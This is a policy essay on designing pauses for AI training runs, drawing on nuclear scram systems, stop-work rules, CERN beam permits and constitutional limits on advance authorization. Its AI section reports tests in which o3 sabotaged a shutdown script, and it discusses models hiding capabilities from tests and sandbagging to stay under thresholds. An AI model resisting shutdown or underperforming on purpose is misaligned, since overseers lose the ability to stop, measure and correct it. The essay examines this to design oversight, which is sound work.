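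Chen found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, all four were false alarms, since prices were falling because of real news about a pandemic. But the halts may have helped keep trading orderly afterwards, and four cases in ten days are too few to tell. They are better evidence that a wide threshold does little harm than that halts help.

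Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices. The second suggestion would reduce false alarms, but someone would have to judge what counts as disorderly. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had that kind of discretion and used it too slowly.

### Why the same threshold can attract or repel

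Banks keep extra capital to stay away from a threshold, but traders who expect a halt rush to sell, which pushes the market towards it. They behave differently mainly because a bank controls its own indicator and a trader does not. A bank can raise its capital ratio, and its owners lose heavily if the ratio falls. A single trader cannot stop the market from falling, but can sell before everyone else does. Like traders, AI developers could be tempted to rush, in their case to finish their work before a limit applied.

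A bank trigger can also make a bank more likely to reach the threshold. Some people GAO interviewed said investors avoid putting money into a weak bank because a closure would wipe them out, which makes the closure more likely. Faster indicators might make this worse. If regulators had to restrict any bank that lost, say, 10% of its deposits in a week, customers who saw withdrawals reach 8% would have a good reason to withdraw their own money.

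Regulators could keep such an indicator secret, as they already do with their ratings of individual banks. This would prevent it from causing a run, but depositors could not see when supervisors had ignored it. Alternatively, the first response could be one that depositors have no reason to fear, such as a ban on further growth. If regulators had imposed such a ban on Silicon Valley Bank in 2021, it would not have frozen anyone's money, and the bank would have had fewer uninsured deposits to lose.

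## Who may stop a dangerous machine, and who may restart it?

Bank supervisors watched Silicon Valley Bank weaken for years and still acted too late. An American nuclear reactor, by contrast, shuts itself down within seconds when its sensors detect certain dangers, and its operators can also shut it down by pressing a button. Restarting it takes longer and sometimes requires the regulator's consent. Offshore drilling and particle physics have similar rules, and AI developers could adopt some of these rules for training runs.

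### From the sensor to the control rods

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Control rods absorb neutrons, and electromagnets hold most of the rods out of the core during operation. A *scram* is a rapid shutdown, started by an automatic system or an operator, in which the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

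The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors. Its training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes how a shutdown signal travels through one type of reactor. Four separate sensors measure the pressure of the cooling water. At 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), the operators get a warning. At 2,400 psi, a device behind each sensor cuts the current to a set of relays. Logic circuits compare the sensors in pairs, and if both sensors in any pair show excessive pressure, circuit breakers open, the electromagnets lose power and the rods fall. Both sensors must detect the same problem, so one high-pressure reading and one low-water reading will not cause a scram.

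The current has to keep flowing for the reactor to keep running. If the whole protection system loses power, the reactor scrams.

### Why any two of four sensors

Suppose that each sensor fails to respond to a real danger 1% of the time and gives a false signal 1% of the time, and that the sensors fail independently. Designers can combine them in several ways:

| What causes a scram | Missed alarms | False alarms |
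| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Any two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Any two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

With four sensors, the system misses a danger only if at least three fail to respond. The chance that three particular sensors all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and there are four ways to choose the three, so the total chance is about four in a million. A false scram requires at least two false signals. The chance that both sensors in a particular pair give one is one in 10,000, and there are six pairs, so the total chance is about six in 10,000.

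Adding a fourth sensor to a three-sensor system doubles the false alarms but cuts the missed alarms by a factor of about 75. That is worthwhile when a false scram loses some electricity and a missed one could melt the core. The fourth sensor also makes testing easier, because technicians can switch off one sensor and still have a system that needs two out of three. With only three sensors, according to the manual, they set the one being tested to signal danger, so during the test a single false signal from either of the others will shut the reactor down.

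### When the parts fail together

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If just 1% of a sensor's failures had a cause that disabled all four, such as a badly calibrated batch, the system would miss about one danger in 10,000, roughly 25 times as many as in the table.

The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) used 15 years of operating records to estimate that the scram system in Combustion Engineering reactors would fail about seven times in every million times it was needed. Shared faults accounted for about 99% of that risk. They mainly affected the relays and breakers, which every signal has to pass through.

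In the four versions that the NRC studied, the operators' button removed between 13% and 78% of the remaining risk. An independent button would remove 99% if operators failed to press it one time in a hundred. The actual button removed less, presumably because it relies on some of the same equipment. For another manufacturer's reactors, NRC (1998) found that the button removed about 99% of the risk in one design and 48% in the other.

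The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had such a shared fault in February 1983. In a Westinghouse reactor like this one, opening either of two breakers drops the rods, as the NRC's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* explains. On 22 February, while the plant was starting up, the protection system detected low water in a steam generator and sent the shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators pressed the shutdown button about three seconds later, and the reactor stopped. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the investigation that followed examined why the operators had pressed the button but missed the failure of both breakers.

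The plant restarted, and on 25 February the breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn relays that staff had maintained improperly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* notes that nobody had spotted the first failure, although control room data showed it. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, for starting the reactor with broken safety equipment.

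Afterwards the NRC required every plant to have a procedure for analysing an unplanned shutdown and deciding when the reactor could restart safely. Plants also had to record enough data to diagnose the cause. A later rule required reactors like those in the training manual to have a second scram system, independent of the first. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the second system cuts power to the control rods at a different point in the circuit when two of four pressure sensors read more than 2,450 psi.

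### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Technical specifications* reproduces as of July 2026, requires each reactor to have *safety limits* for quantities such as pressure. The scram setting must be cautious enough that the automatic system acts before the reactor exceeds them. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit anyway, the company must shut it down and find and correct the cause. The company may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorizes it.

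After an ordinary scram, where the reactor stayed within its limits, the company reviews the event and decides when to restart. A company that shuts down after a strong earthquake must first show the NRC that the shaking did no damage that matters for safety. The condition for restarting therefore depends on how serious the event was. If the NRC had to approve every restart, each false alarm would cost more, and companies would have a stronger reason to argue for looser settings.

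Under the same section, a company whose safety equipment breaks must either shut down the reactor or take the remedial steps its licence allows. Standard wording from 1980 sets a timetable for cases that the licence does not otherwise cover. The reactor must be in standby within one hour, in hot shutdown within the next six hours and in cold shutdown within another 30, according to the NRC. This gives staff time to fix the fault and avoids the risks of an abrupt stop. The NRC has examined whether shutting down fast with safety equipment out of order could be more dangerous than continuing to run.

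No set of rules covers every accident, so section 50.54(x) authorizes a company in advance to depart from its licence in an emergency if this is immediately needed to protect the public and no action the licence allows would obviously protect people equally well. According to the eCFR, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. Such an operator is normally on shift, so the company doesn't have to call Washington first. A company could not use the clause just to avoid losing money.

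These rules may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that the NRC had finalized the first major change, which concerns the evidence companies may use to license new designs.

### The shutdown that Davis-Besse put off

When the rules leave the decision to people, the cost of stopping influences what they decide. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracks in metal tubes on top of other reactors, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned one of these plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

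In March, workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure.

The plant's licence already required a shutdown if coolant leaked through the metal of the reactor vessel. But nobody had looked closely enough to find the leak, so the requirement was never triggered. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The inspector general also criticized the agency for in effect requiring proof that a plant was dangerous before closing it, even though the company was supposed to show that the plant was safe.

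At $40 per megawatt-hour, a reactor of this size sells somewhat less than $1 million of electricity a day, so the extra weeks were worth perhaps $40 million. Repairs and replacement power eventually cost FirstEnergy around $600 million. The NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2004.

### When any worker may stop the job

*Stop-work authority* is the right of any worker to halt a task they believe is dangerous. The US Department of Energy gives it to workers at its nuclear sites and laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids power companies to punish employees for raising safety concerns. Under a 2013 rule for offshore oil and gas, everyone on a platform or rig may stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger has passed, and that decision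 must be recorded in writing.

Workers use the right less often than the rules intend. In a survey published in 2011 by the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, more than 2,600 employees said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. Many expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overstate how often they do the right thing.

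Fear of managers can also keep workers from stopping a dangerous operation. On the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, 46% of crew members surveyed in March 2010 thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, even though the rig's owner, Transocean, had a stop-work policy. The next month, the crew misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed, and carried on. The well blew out and killed eleven people. Fear may have had little to do with that decision, since people who think a test went well have no reason to use their right to stop work.

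Pressure to finish the job also deters people from stopping work. A 2018 study of stop-work decisions by David Weber and colleagues takes its title from the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Workers who notice a hazard often change how they do the job and keep going, which may be sensible but leaves no record of the danger. A low number of stoppages can therefore mean that a site is safe, that workers are afraid to stop, or that they are working around hazards.

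### Two international laboratories

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to some two dozen countries, whose representatives sit on its council but don't vote on emergency stops. At full design energy, each of the two proton beams in its Large Hadron Collider carries about 360 megajoules, enough to melt half a tonne of copper. Many separate systems monitor the magnets, the equipment and stray particles, and each must continuously send a signal that allows the beam to circulate. If any of these signals stops, magnets steer the beam out of the ring into a graphite block within about 0.3 milliseconds.

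CERN requires only one vote to stop the beam because a false alarm usually wastes a few hours of research. Operators can disregard some inputs, but only while the beam is too weak to do damage. After each dump, software checks whether the dump system worked correctly. If it finds a fault, no new beam can enter until an operator or an expert clears the fault. This precaution would have caught Salem's first failure. Operators then circulate a weak beam before a strong one.

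ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its founding agreement requires it to follow French nuclear safety law. The French regulator, ASN, had set a *hold point*, a stage the project could not pass without its consent, before workers permanently joined the sections of the reactor vessel. In January 2022 ASN refused to lift the hold point because it wanted more evidence about radiation shielding, the load on the building's foundations and how to weld sections whose edges did not match.

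Here the work could not continue without ASN's approval, so ASN did not have to prove any danger, and ITER's members could not outvote it. Later in 2022 ITER reported cracks in cooling pipes and needed major repairs anyway. It lowered a vessel section into the assembly pit again in April 2025. It is hard to say how much of the delay ASN caused, but the hold came before the welding, when repairs were still comparatively easy.

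### What happens when a training run stops

In a training run, thousands of chips work through text or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the numbers that make up the model. An engineer can end the job with one command, and the chips stop within seconds or minutes. Training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, which contains the model's numbers, the training method's running totals and the position in the data. A restarted run continues from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then.

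Developers routinely stop and restart training runs. Meta reported in 2024 that the training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unexpectedly. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers also stop runs when the model's error suddenly jumps, then go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that seems to have caused the jump.

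Stopping is harder in later stages of training, when the model may act as an agent that runs programs or uses the internet. Ending the training job does not undo the agent's earlier actions or stop programs it started on other computers. A full halt would also have to shut down those programs and cancel the agent's passwords and network access. In 2025 tests by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. The stop command therefore needs to run on equipment the agent cannot reach.

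Developers could also copy CERN's permission system. A run would continue only while authorized people kept renewing a permit. If they did not renew it, the software would save a checkpoint and stop the run.

### What idle chips cost

Suppose a project rents 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $250,000 an hour. It saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so a sudden halt wastes 15 minutes of work on average, worth about $62,000. Staying halted costs far more, at $6 million a day in rent. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, switching the chips off saves only about $10,000 an hour, or 4% of the rent.

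By the earlier formula, if a halt would prevent a net loss of $1 billion, a one-day pause is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 0.6%. For a 90-day pause, which costs $540 million, the probability must exceed 35%. A project can therefore justify stopping for a day on weak evidence.

This overstates the cost if the chips can do other work during the pause, such as serving customers with an existing model, and understates it if a competitor gets ahead. Executives may worry more about a competitor's lead than about the rent, and that lead is harder to put a figure on.

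### Who can stop a run inside a company

An engineer on duty can usually halt a run that has a technical fault. Halting it because the model might be dangerous has been a decision for executives. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy made a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant decisions on training and release. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay the release of a model, which is a different power from stopping its training. Neither company gave ordinary staff anything like the offshore worker's right to stop, or required an outsider's consent to resume. (Whether such arrangements held up when models reached the companies' own thresholds is a separate matter.)

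Giving AI staff the right to stop work would be cheap if it covered only the first day of a stoppage. On the figures above, ten needless one-day stoppages a year would cost $60 million, about 3% of the annual rent. The offshore evidence suggests that staff would use the right too rarely, especially if colleagues blamed them for losing a race.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Engineers know roughly what pressure a reactor can take. The emergency shutdown, or scram, comes at 2,400 psi. According to the NRC's manual, damage is possible above 3,200 psi, and above 3,500 psi the vessel's lid could lift. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for an AI model, so a developer cannot tell how much margin a threshold leaves. Researchers also disagree about how well tests measure dangerous abilities.

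Four tests of a model are also unlikely to fail independently, because a model that can recognize when it is being tested and hide what it can do may pass all four. A fifth test of the same kind would help about as little as another sensor from the badly calibrated batch. Different evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, would help more.

A halted model is also harder to make safe than a halted reactor. After an emergency shutdown, a reactor still gives off several per cent of its full heat and needs cooling. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling. That heat fades over time, whereas a saved checkpoint stays just as capable, and anyone who steals a copy can resume the training elsewhere.

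## What may governments constitutionally authorize in advance?

An American reactor operator may depart from the terms of the plant's licence in an emergency because the regulator, under a law passed by Congress, gave permission in advance. Governments can give an international body similar advance permission only as far as their constitutions allow. The limits are strictest for armed force, where parliaments often keep a vote on each deployment. Courts have been more flexible about international rules for private companies and shared money, but they have set conditions on both.

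### Treaties and American troops

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, after a broadly worded 1964 resolution had led to years of war in Vietnam. Section 2(c) recognizes three situations in which the president may send troops into hostilities: Congress has declared war, a statute specifically allows it, or someone has attacked the United States, its territories or its armed forces. The section does not include an attack on an ally.

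Under Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution, as published on GovInfo, nobody may infer authority to go to war from a law, including a budget, unless that law specifically authorizes the use of troops and states that it is meant to count under the Resolution. A treaty gives no authority unless Congress has also passed a law in those terms. Even if two-thirds of the Senate approved a treaty obliging its members to attack any country that crossed a certain line, the president would still need a statute, which also takes the consent of the House of Representatives. As a small exception for alliances, American officers may work in the headquarters of international commands that existed in 1973, such as NATO's, without new permission.

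Presidents have often disputed or worked around the War Powers Resolution. It requires them to withdraw troops within 60 to 90 days unless Congress agrees to the operation, but the period starts with a particular kind of report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, only one of which cited the provision that starts the period.

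Section 8 controls the form of Congress's consent much better than its scope, so a specific statute can still be very broad. The authorization that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reproduced by Justia, cites section 8 as required. It allows force against any country, organization or person that the president "determines" took part in the attacks or sheltered those who did. The president therefore certifies who meets that condition, and the authorization has no expiry date. Presidents went on using it for more than two decades, including against groups founded after 2001.

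### The standing force that Congress offered

In 1945, Congress was willing to approve a force for international use in a single vote. Section 6 of the UN Participation Act let the president negotiate an agreement with the UN Security Council listing the troops that the United States would keep available, their readiness and their general location. Once Congress approved the agreement, the president would not need further authorization from Congress to provide those troops when the Security Council called for them, according to the text on OpenJurist. Under a proviso quoted by PolicyRisk, he could not use the section to send more than the agreement listed. Congress also took little risk of being drawn into a war, because the United States could veto any call.

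No country ever signed such an agreement. The military chiefs of the five permanent members reported in April 1947 that they disagreed on basic points. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to supply equal forces, which would have kept the total small. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, so that one country could send more ships and another more soldiers. They also disagreed about bases and how soon troops had to go home, and by 1948 the talks had stalled. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman sent troops on a recommendation from the Security Council, without asking Congress for authorization.

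By contrast, presidents have often used Section 5 of the same act, which lets them apply economic sanctions that the Security Council has ordered. They used it against Rhodesia in the 1960s and Haiti in the 1990s. In 1971 Congress took back part of its consent on Rhodesia by allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome in breach of the UN sanctions, and a federal appeals court ruled that it was free to do so. Congress can therefore withdraw advance consent by passing a new law, even if doing so breaks a treaty.

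### Germany's parliamentary army

The German parliament, the Bundestag, must normally approve every armed deployment abroad before it begins. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in July 1994, in a case about missions under the UN and NATO. It held that Germany could take part in such missions, but that joining the organizations did not count as parliament's consent to any particular mission.

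In 2008 the court applied the rule to NATO's 2003 deployment of AWACS radar aircraft to Türkiye. Sending them to watch over the country shortly before the Iraq war had ended a dispute within the alliance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) recounts that Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights. The aircraft were unarmed but could direct fighters, and from 20 March 2003 NATO's rules allowed its forces to attack aircraft with clearly hostile intent. Chancellor Schröder called the flights routine and did not ask for a vote. An opposition motion demanding one failed by 303 votes to 274.

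The judges found that the government had violated parliament's rights. Parliament must vote when there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict, and the court decides for itself whether that expectation existed. Neither NATO's approval nor the majority's rejection of the motion could replace this vote.

Parliament's consent to a treaty authorizes more in advance when no German soldiers leave the country. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) describe its rejection of a challenge by the Greens to the stationing of American nuclear missiles in Germany. The government had agreed to the missiles without a specific law, and the court held that parliament's approval of the NATO treaty in the 1950s was enough. An American president could therefore fire nuclear missiles from German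 soil decades later without a new vote in parliament, although a German radar operator needed one to fly over Türkiye.

A 2005 act sets out the procedure. Planning and preparation need no vote, so Germany can take part in the kind of staging that NATO's commander may order by himself. For small missions of minor importance, the Bundestag's consent counts as given unless a parliamentary group or 5% of Bundestag members ask for a debate within seven days. In cases of imminent danger, the government may deploy troops first and seek consent afterwards, but it must bring them home if the Bundestag refuses.

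In 2015, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the emergency exception to the rule that parliament must approve armed deployments in advance. The case concerned a mission on 26 February 2011, when armed German soldiers flew into Nafurah, in the Libyan desert, and evacuated 132 people, 22 of them German. The mission was over before parliament could have voted. According to the court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), the government did not have to seek approval for a mission that parliament could no longer influence, but it did have to report to parliament promptly, normally in writing.

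An emergency order is fully valid from the start. If parliament later refuses approval, the mission must end, but the orders already given to soldiers remain lawful. Judges fully review whether danger really was imminent, on the facts known at the time and without deferring to the government, because otherwise the exception could gradually become the rule. The power is also limited to the case at hand. It lets Germany act within hours, but would be hard to turn into a standing permission for an international council to send German troops.

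### An Irish lock with a foreign key

Under Ireland's *triple lock*, the government may send more than 12 soldiers on an international mission only if the cabinet, the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and the UN have all approved. In *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2025*, Sweeney (2025) traces the rule to a 1960 statute. A General Assembly resolution can satisfy the UN requirement, but the Security Council normally sets up such missions, so in practice any of its five permanent members can block a deployment that the Irish government and parliament both want.

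The UN condition can also end Ireland's participation in a mission without the Irish government deciding to withdraw. Ireland recently left Operation IRINI, a European naval mission against arms smuggling in the Mediterranean, because the Security Council's mandate had lapsed, according to RTÉ's *Legislation to remove Triple Lock expected to be enacted*.

In June 2026 the government introduced a bill to remove the UN condition. The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the cabinet send up to 50 soldiers without a Dáil vote. The Dáil would vote on larger contingents but not on their replacements. Troops could assemble with an international force before the vote, but not deploy. A parliamentary committee had wanted more safeguards, including an independent legal review before each deployment and at intervals during it, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on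 Defence and National Security publishes report on pre-legislative scrutiny* (2025).

The Dáil backed the bill in principle by 79 votes to 71 on 21 October (Burne, 2026, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*). Opponents see the UN condition as central to Irish neutrality, and some members of the governing Fianna Fáil party were uneasy too. One of them, Willie O'Dea, proposed requiring approval from the General Assembly, where no country has a veto (Loughlin, 2026, *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*). On 3 December the government agreed to keep the UN condition for *peace enforcement* missions, which can use force without the consent of the parties to a conflict (The Irish Times, 2026, *UN mandate will still be needed for Irish troops to be sent*). Twelve Fianna Fáil members then said they would support the bill (McNally, 2026, *12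 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill*).

As Sweeney explains, only the Security Council can authorize peace enforcement under the UN Charter. If the compromise becomes law, foreign governments will no longer be able to veto Ireland's participation in ordinary peacekeeping, but they will still be able to veto its participation in the missions most likely to involve fighting.

### When an international decision is not a law

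Members of a treaty often agree on its details after it is in force. An American case, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), concerned whether such decisions bind anyone inside a country. Growers of strawberries, tomatoes and other crops killed soil pests with methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, rich countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the members approved each year. The members approved an amount for the United States, with conditions about using existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had broken those conditions by allowing too much new production.

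The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it could not enforce the conditions. The Senate had approved the treaty by the two-thirds majority required to bind the United States (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*), but neither house had voted on the members' later decisions. The court thought that treating those decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international meeting. It avoided these problems by treating the decisions as political commitments between governments, so it never ruled that such a handover would be unconstitutional, although many people cite the case as if it had.

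Congress has given some later decisions under the Montreal Protocol legal force in the United States. Section 606 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to issue stricter rules if the treaty's members change it to phase out a chemical faster. Companies must then obey an American regulation, which they can challenge in an American court. This process is slow because the EPA must first publish a proposal and consider comments. A law meant for emergencies would have to let the regulator act at once and hear objections later.

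Some U.S. laws also let an international instrument take effect after the executive sends it to Congress, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it by a deadline (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The president can veto that resolution, so stopping the instrument may require a two-thirds vote in both houses. EU countries have gone further by transferring some lawmaking powers to the EU by treaty, so an EU regulation binds companies directly.

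### How much power can Congress hand over?

The US Supreme Court has recently accepted broad delegation where Congress was clear, and rejected it where a president relied on vague wording. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Congress had let a federal agency set the fees that pay for the fund, and the agency relied on a private company's calculations. The majority found that the law gave the agency enough guidance and that the company only advised it. The ruling is encouraging for a law that lets an outside expert certify that a threshold has been reached, so long as an American official makes the final decision.

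In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. The law allows him to "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, but doesn't mention tariffs. Two years earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean. A president who stretched an old statute to carry out an international trigger would run a large risk of losing in court. Congress would do better to pass a law that specifies the trigger, who certifies it and what follows.

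### A ceiling for the rescue fund

Germany's Constitutional Court has set out how far a parliament may commit money in advance. In 2012 euro countries created the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund that lends to members in financial trouble. Its capital was €700 billion, but members paid in only €80 billion. If the fund is about to default on its debts, its managing director can demand more of the unpaid capital without a council vote, and members must pay within seven days.

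On 12 September 2012, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the country to ratify the treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, on two conditions. Germany's liability could not rise above its share of the fund's capital, about 27% or €190 billion, without the consent of its own representative, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from the German parliament. The euro countries confirmed both conditions in a joint declaration.

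The court reasoned that the Bundestag must keep control of the budget because voters elect it partly to decide how to spend their taxes. The Bundestag may not set up a permanent arrangement that makes Germany liable for whatever other governments decide, especially if nobody can estimate the cost. But it can accept an automatic payment if it has approved the maximum amount and keeps its say over new loans. Even the fund's emergency voting rule requires 85% of the votes, so Germany can block a loan by itself.

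A member that fails to pay loses its votes, so the court added in its final judgment in 2014 that the Bundestag must make sure the money for such demands is available on time. Otherwise Germany could lose its veto just when the fund was making its most expensive decisions.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Some scholars worry that international bodies keep the powers they acquire in a crisis. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), studied the Security Council's fight against terrorism, the World Health Organization's handling of epidemics and the EU's response to the euro crisis. In 2003, for instance, the WHO advised travellers, without asking the governments concerned, to avoid areas with SARS. Two years later its members wrote similar powers into its permanent rules. But other powers shrank again after critics persuaded enough people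 that they were excessive.

Jonathan White's *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) focuses more on how leaders justify such measures. In White's account, leaders avoid responsibility for their choices by claiming that events leave them no alternative. They settle matters in small informal groups and leave parliaments to approve the result. The European rescue fund fits both accounts fairly well. In 2010, governments took a matter of weeks to set up a temporary fund that was meant to last three years, and they replaced it with the permanent one before the three years were over.

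Supporters can reply that consent given in advance, with limits and an expiry date, is still consent. Kreuder-Sonnen and White mostly describe powers that leaders improvised during a crisis. A clause that parliaments debated while they could still refuse it is closer to an ordinary law. Kreuder-Sonnen has himself argued that the EU should write its emergency powers into its constitution. Every member also had to ratify the permanent rescue fund, so it can also be seen as governments seeking proper consent for something they had first done in haste.

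This reply holds only if the limits are effective. Congress authorized force against Iraq in 2002 without an expiry date and did not repeal the authorization until December 2025, 14 years after American troops left at the end of that war. A power that lapses unless parliament renews it is much safer than one that continues until parliament repeals it, because the power then ends if parliament does nothing. Even an expiry date may not constrain the body that gains the power if that body also decides when the emergency exists and when it is over. Germany lets a court check the government's claim, and a joint project could give a similar role to an independent panel.

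### Halting a run, halting a company, coercing a state

A halt to a training run that several governments own together would be the easiest of these to authorize in advance. The governments would be switching off their own machines, so they would not need to send troops or regulate a private company. They would still have to cover the cost, which was $540 million in the earlier example of a 90-day pause of 100,000 chips. A member that paid a fifth of the bill would owe $108 million, which its parliament could approve as a ceiling when it ratified the treaty. An open-ended duty to fund the project through pauses of any length would be harder to defend before the German court. Contracts with any private investors or suppliers would also need to allow for a halt.

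A council that wanted to stop a private company's training run would need a law in the country where the company operates. In the United States, after *NRDC v. EPA*, a vote by an international council would probably not be enough by itself. Congress could pass a statute like section 606 that requires a regulator to order a halt when the certifier reports that a threshold has been reached. Without such a statute, the president would be in a weak position, because the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War on the ground that Congress had not authorized it. The company might also demand a hearing or compensation, so a short first halt, with a hearing before any extension, would be easier to defend than an indefinite one. All the members would need such laws, or a company could move its work to a member without one.

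Coercing a country outside the project is the hardest action to authorize in advance, at least if it involves force. Section 8 would require a specific American statute, Germany would need a Bundestag vote except in imminent danger, and Ireland would probably need Security Council approval. The UN Charter also forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization, and the project's members cannot waive that rule on behalf of a country that never joined. They could still agree on plans and position troops beforehand.

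Governments have more freedom to authorize economic sanctions in advance. The 1977 American law still lets a president freeze foreign assets in a declared emergency, because the 2026 ruling concerned only tariffs. Congress could also pass a law tying sanctions to a finding by the project's certifier. EU members would have to agree unanimously each time, unless they had already adopted the sanctions and suspended them, as the Security Council did with Iran.

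## Can AI capability be measured well enough to set off a pause?

A parliament can approve in advance a halt that starts when a certifier reports that an AI model has crossed a threshold, but the certifier needs something to measure. Three of the four main candidates are good enough to start a short pause automatically, at least inside a single project. None of the four can show that a model is harmless, so people would still have to judge when to resume.

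| Indicator | What it measures | When it can be read | Easy way to stay under a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Arithmetic that goes into the model | Before and during training | Use more efficient methods, or label some of the work as something else |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the model predicts text | During the first stage of training | Spoil some predictions on purpose |
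| Combined benchmark index | Performance across many tests | After the later stages | Test with little effort |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether the model can do, or help with, a particular harmful task | Usually after the later stages | Test with little effort |

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the first stage of training, a good estimate is six times the number of adjustable values in the model, times the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion adjustable values and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

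Developers know how much computation a training run will use before it starts. If each of 100,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations after 29 days, so the council could schedule the pause in advance. Legislators like compute thresholds for the same reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

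But a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A pause triggered at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to them. Outsiders had also assumed that the models took much more compute, so a certifier would need the developer's own records.

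Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies got more of their capability gains from "reasoning", where a model does extra computation while answering. A broader count of computation could include some of that work, but someone has to define what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to work even if companies reframe their work to escape it. They would rather count some harmless computing than miss computing that makes models more capable.

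### Predicting the next token

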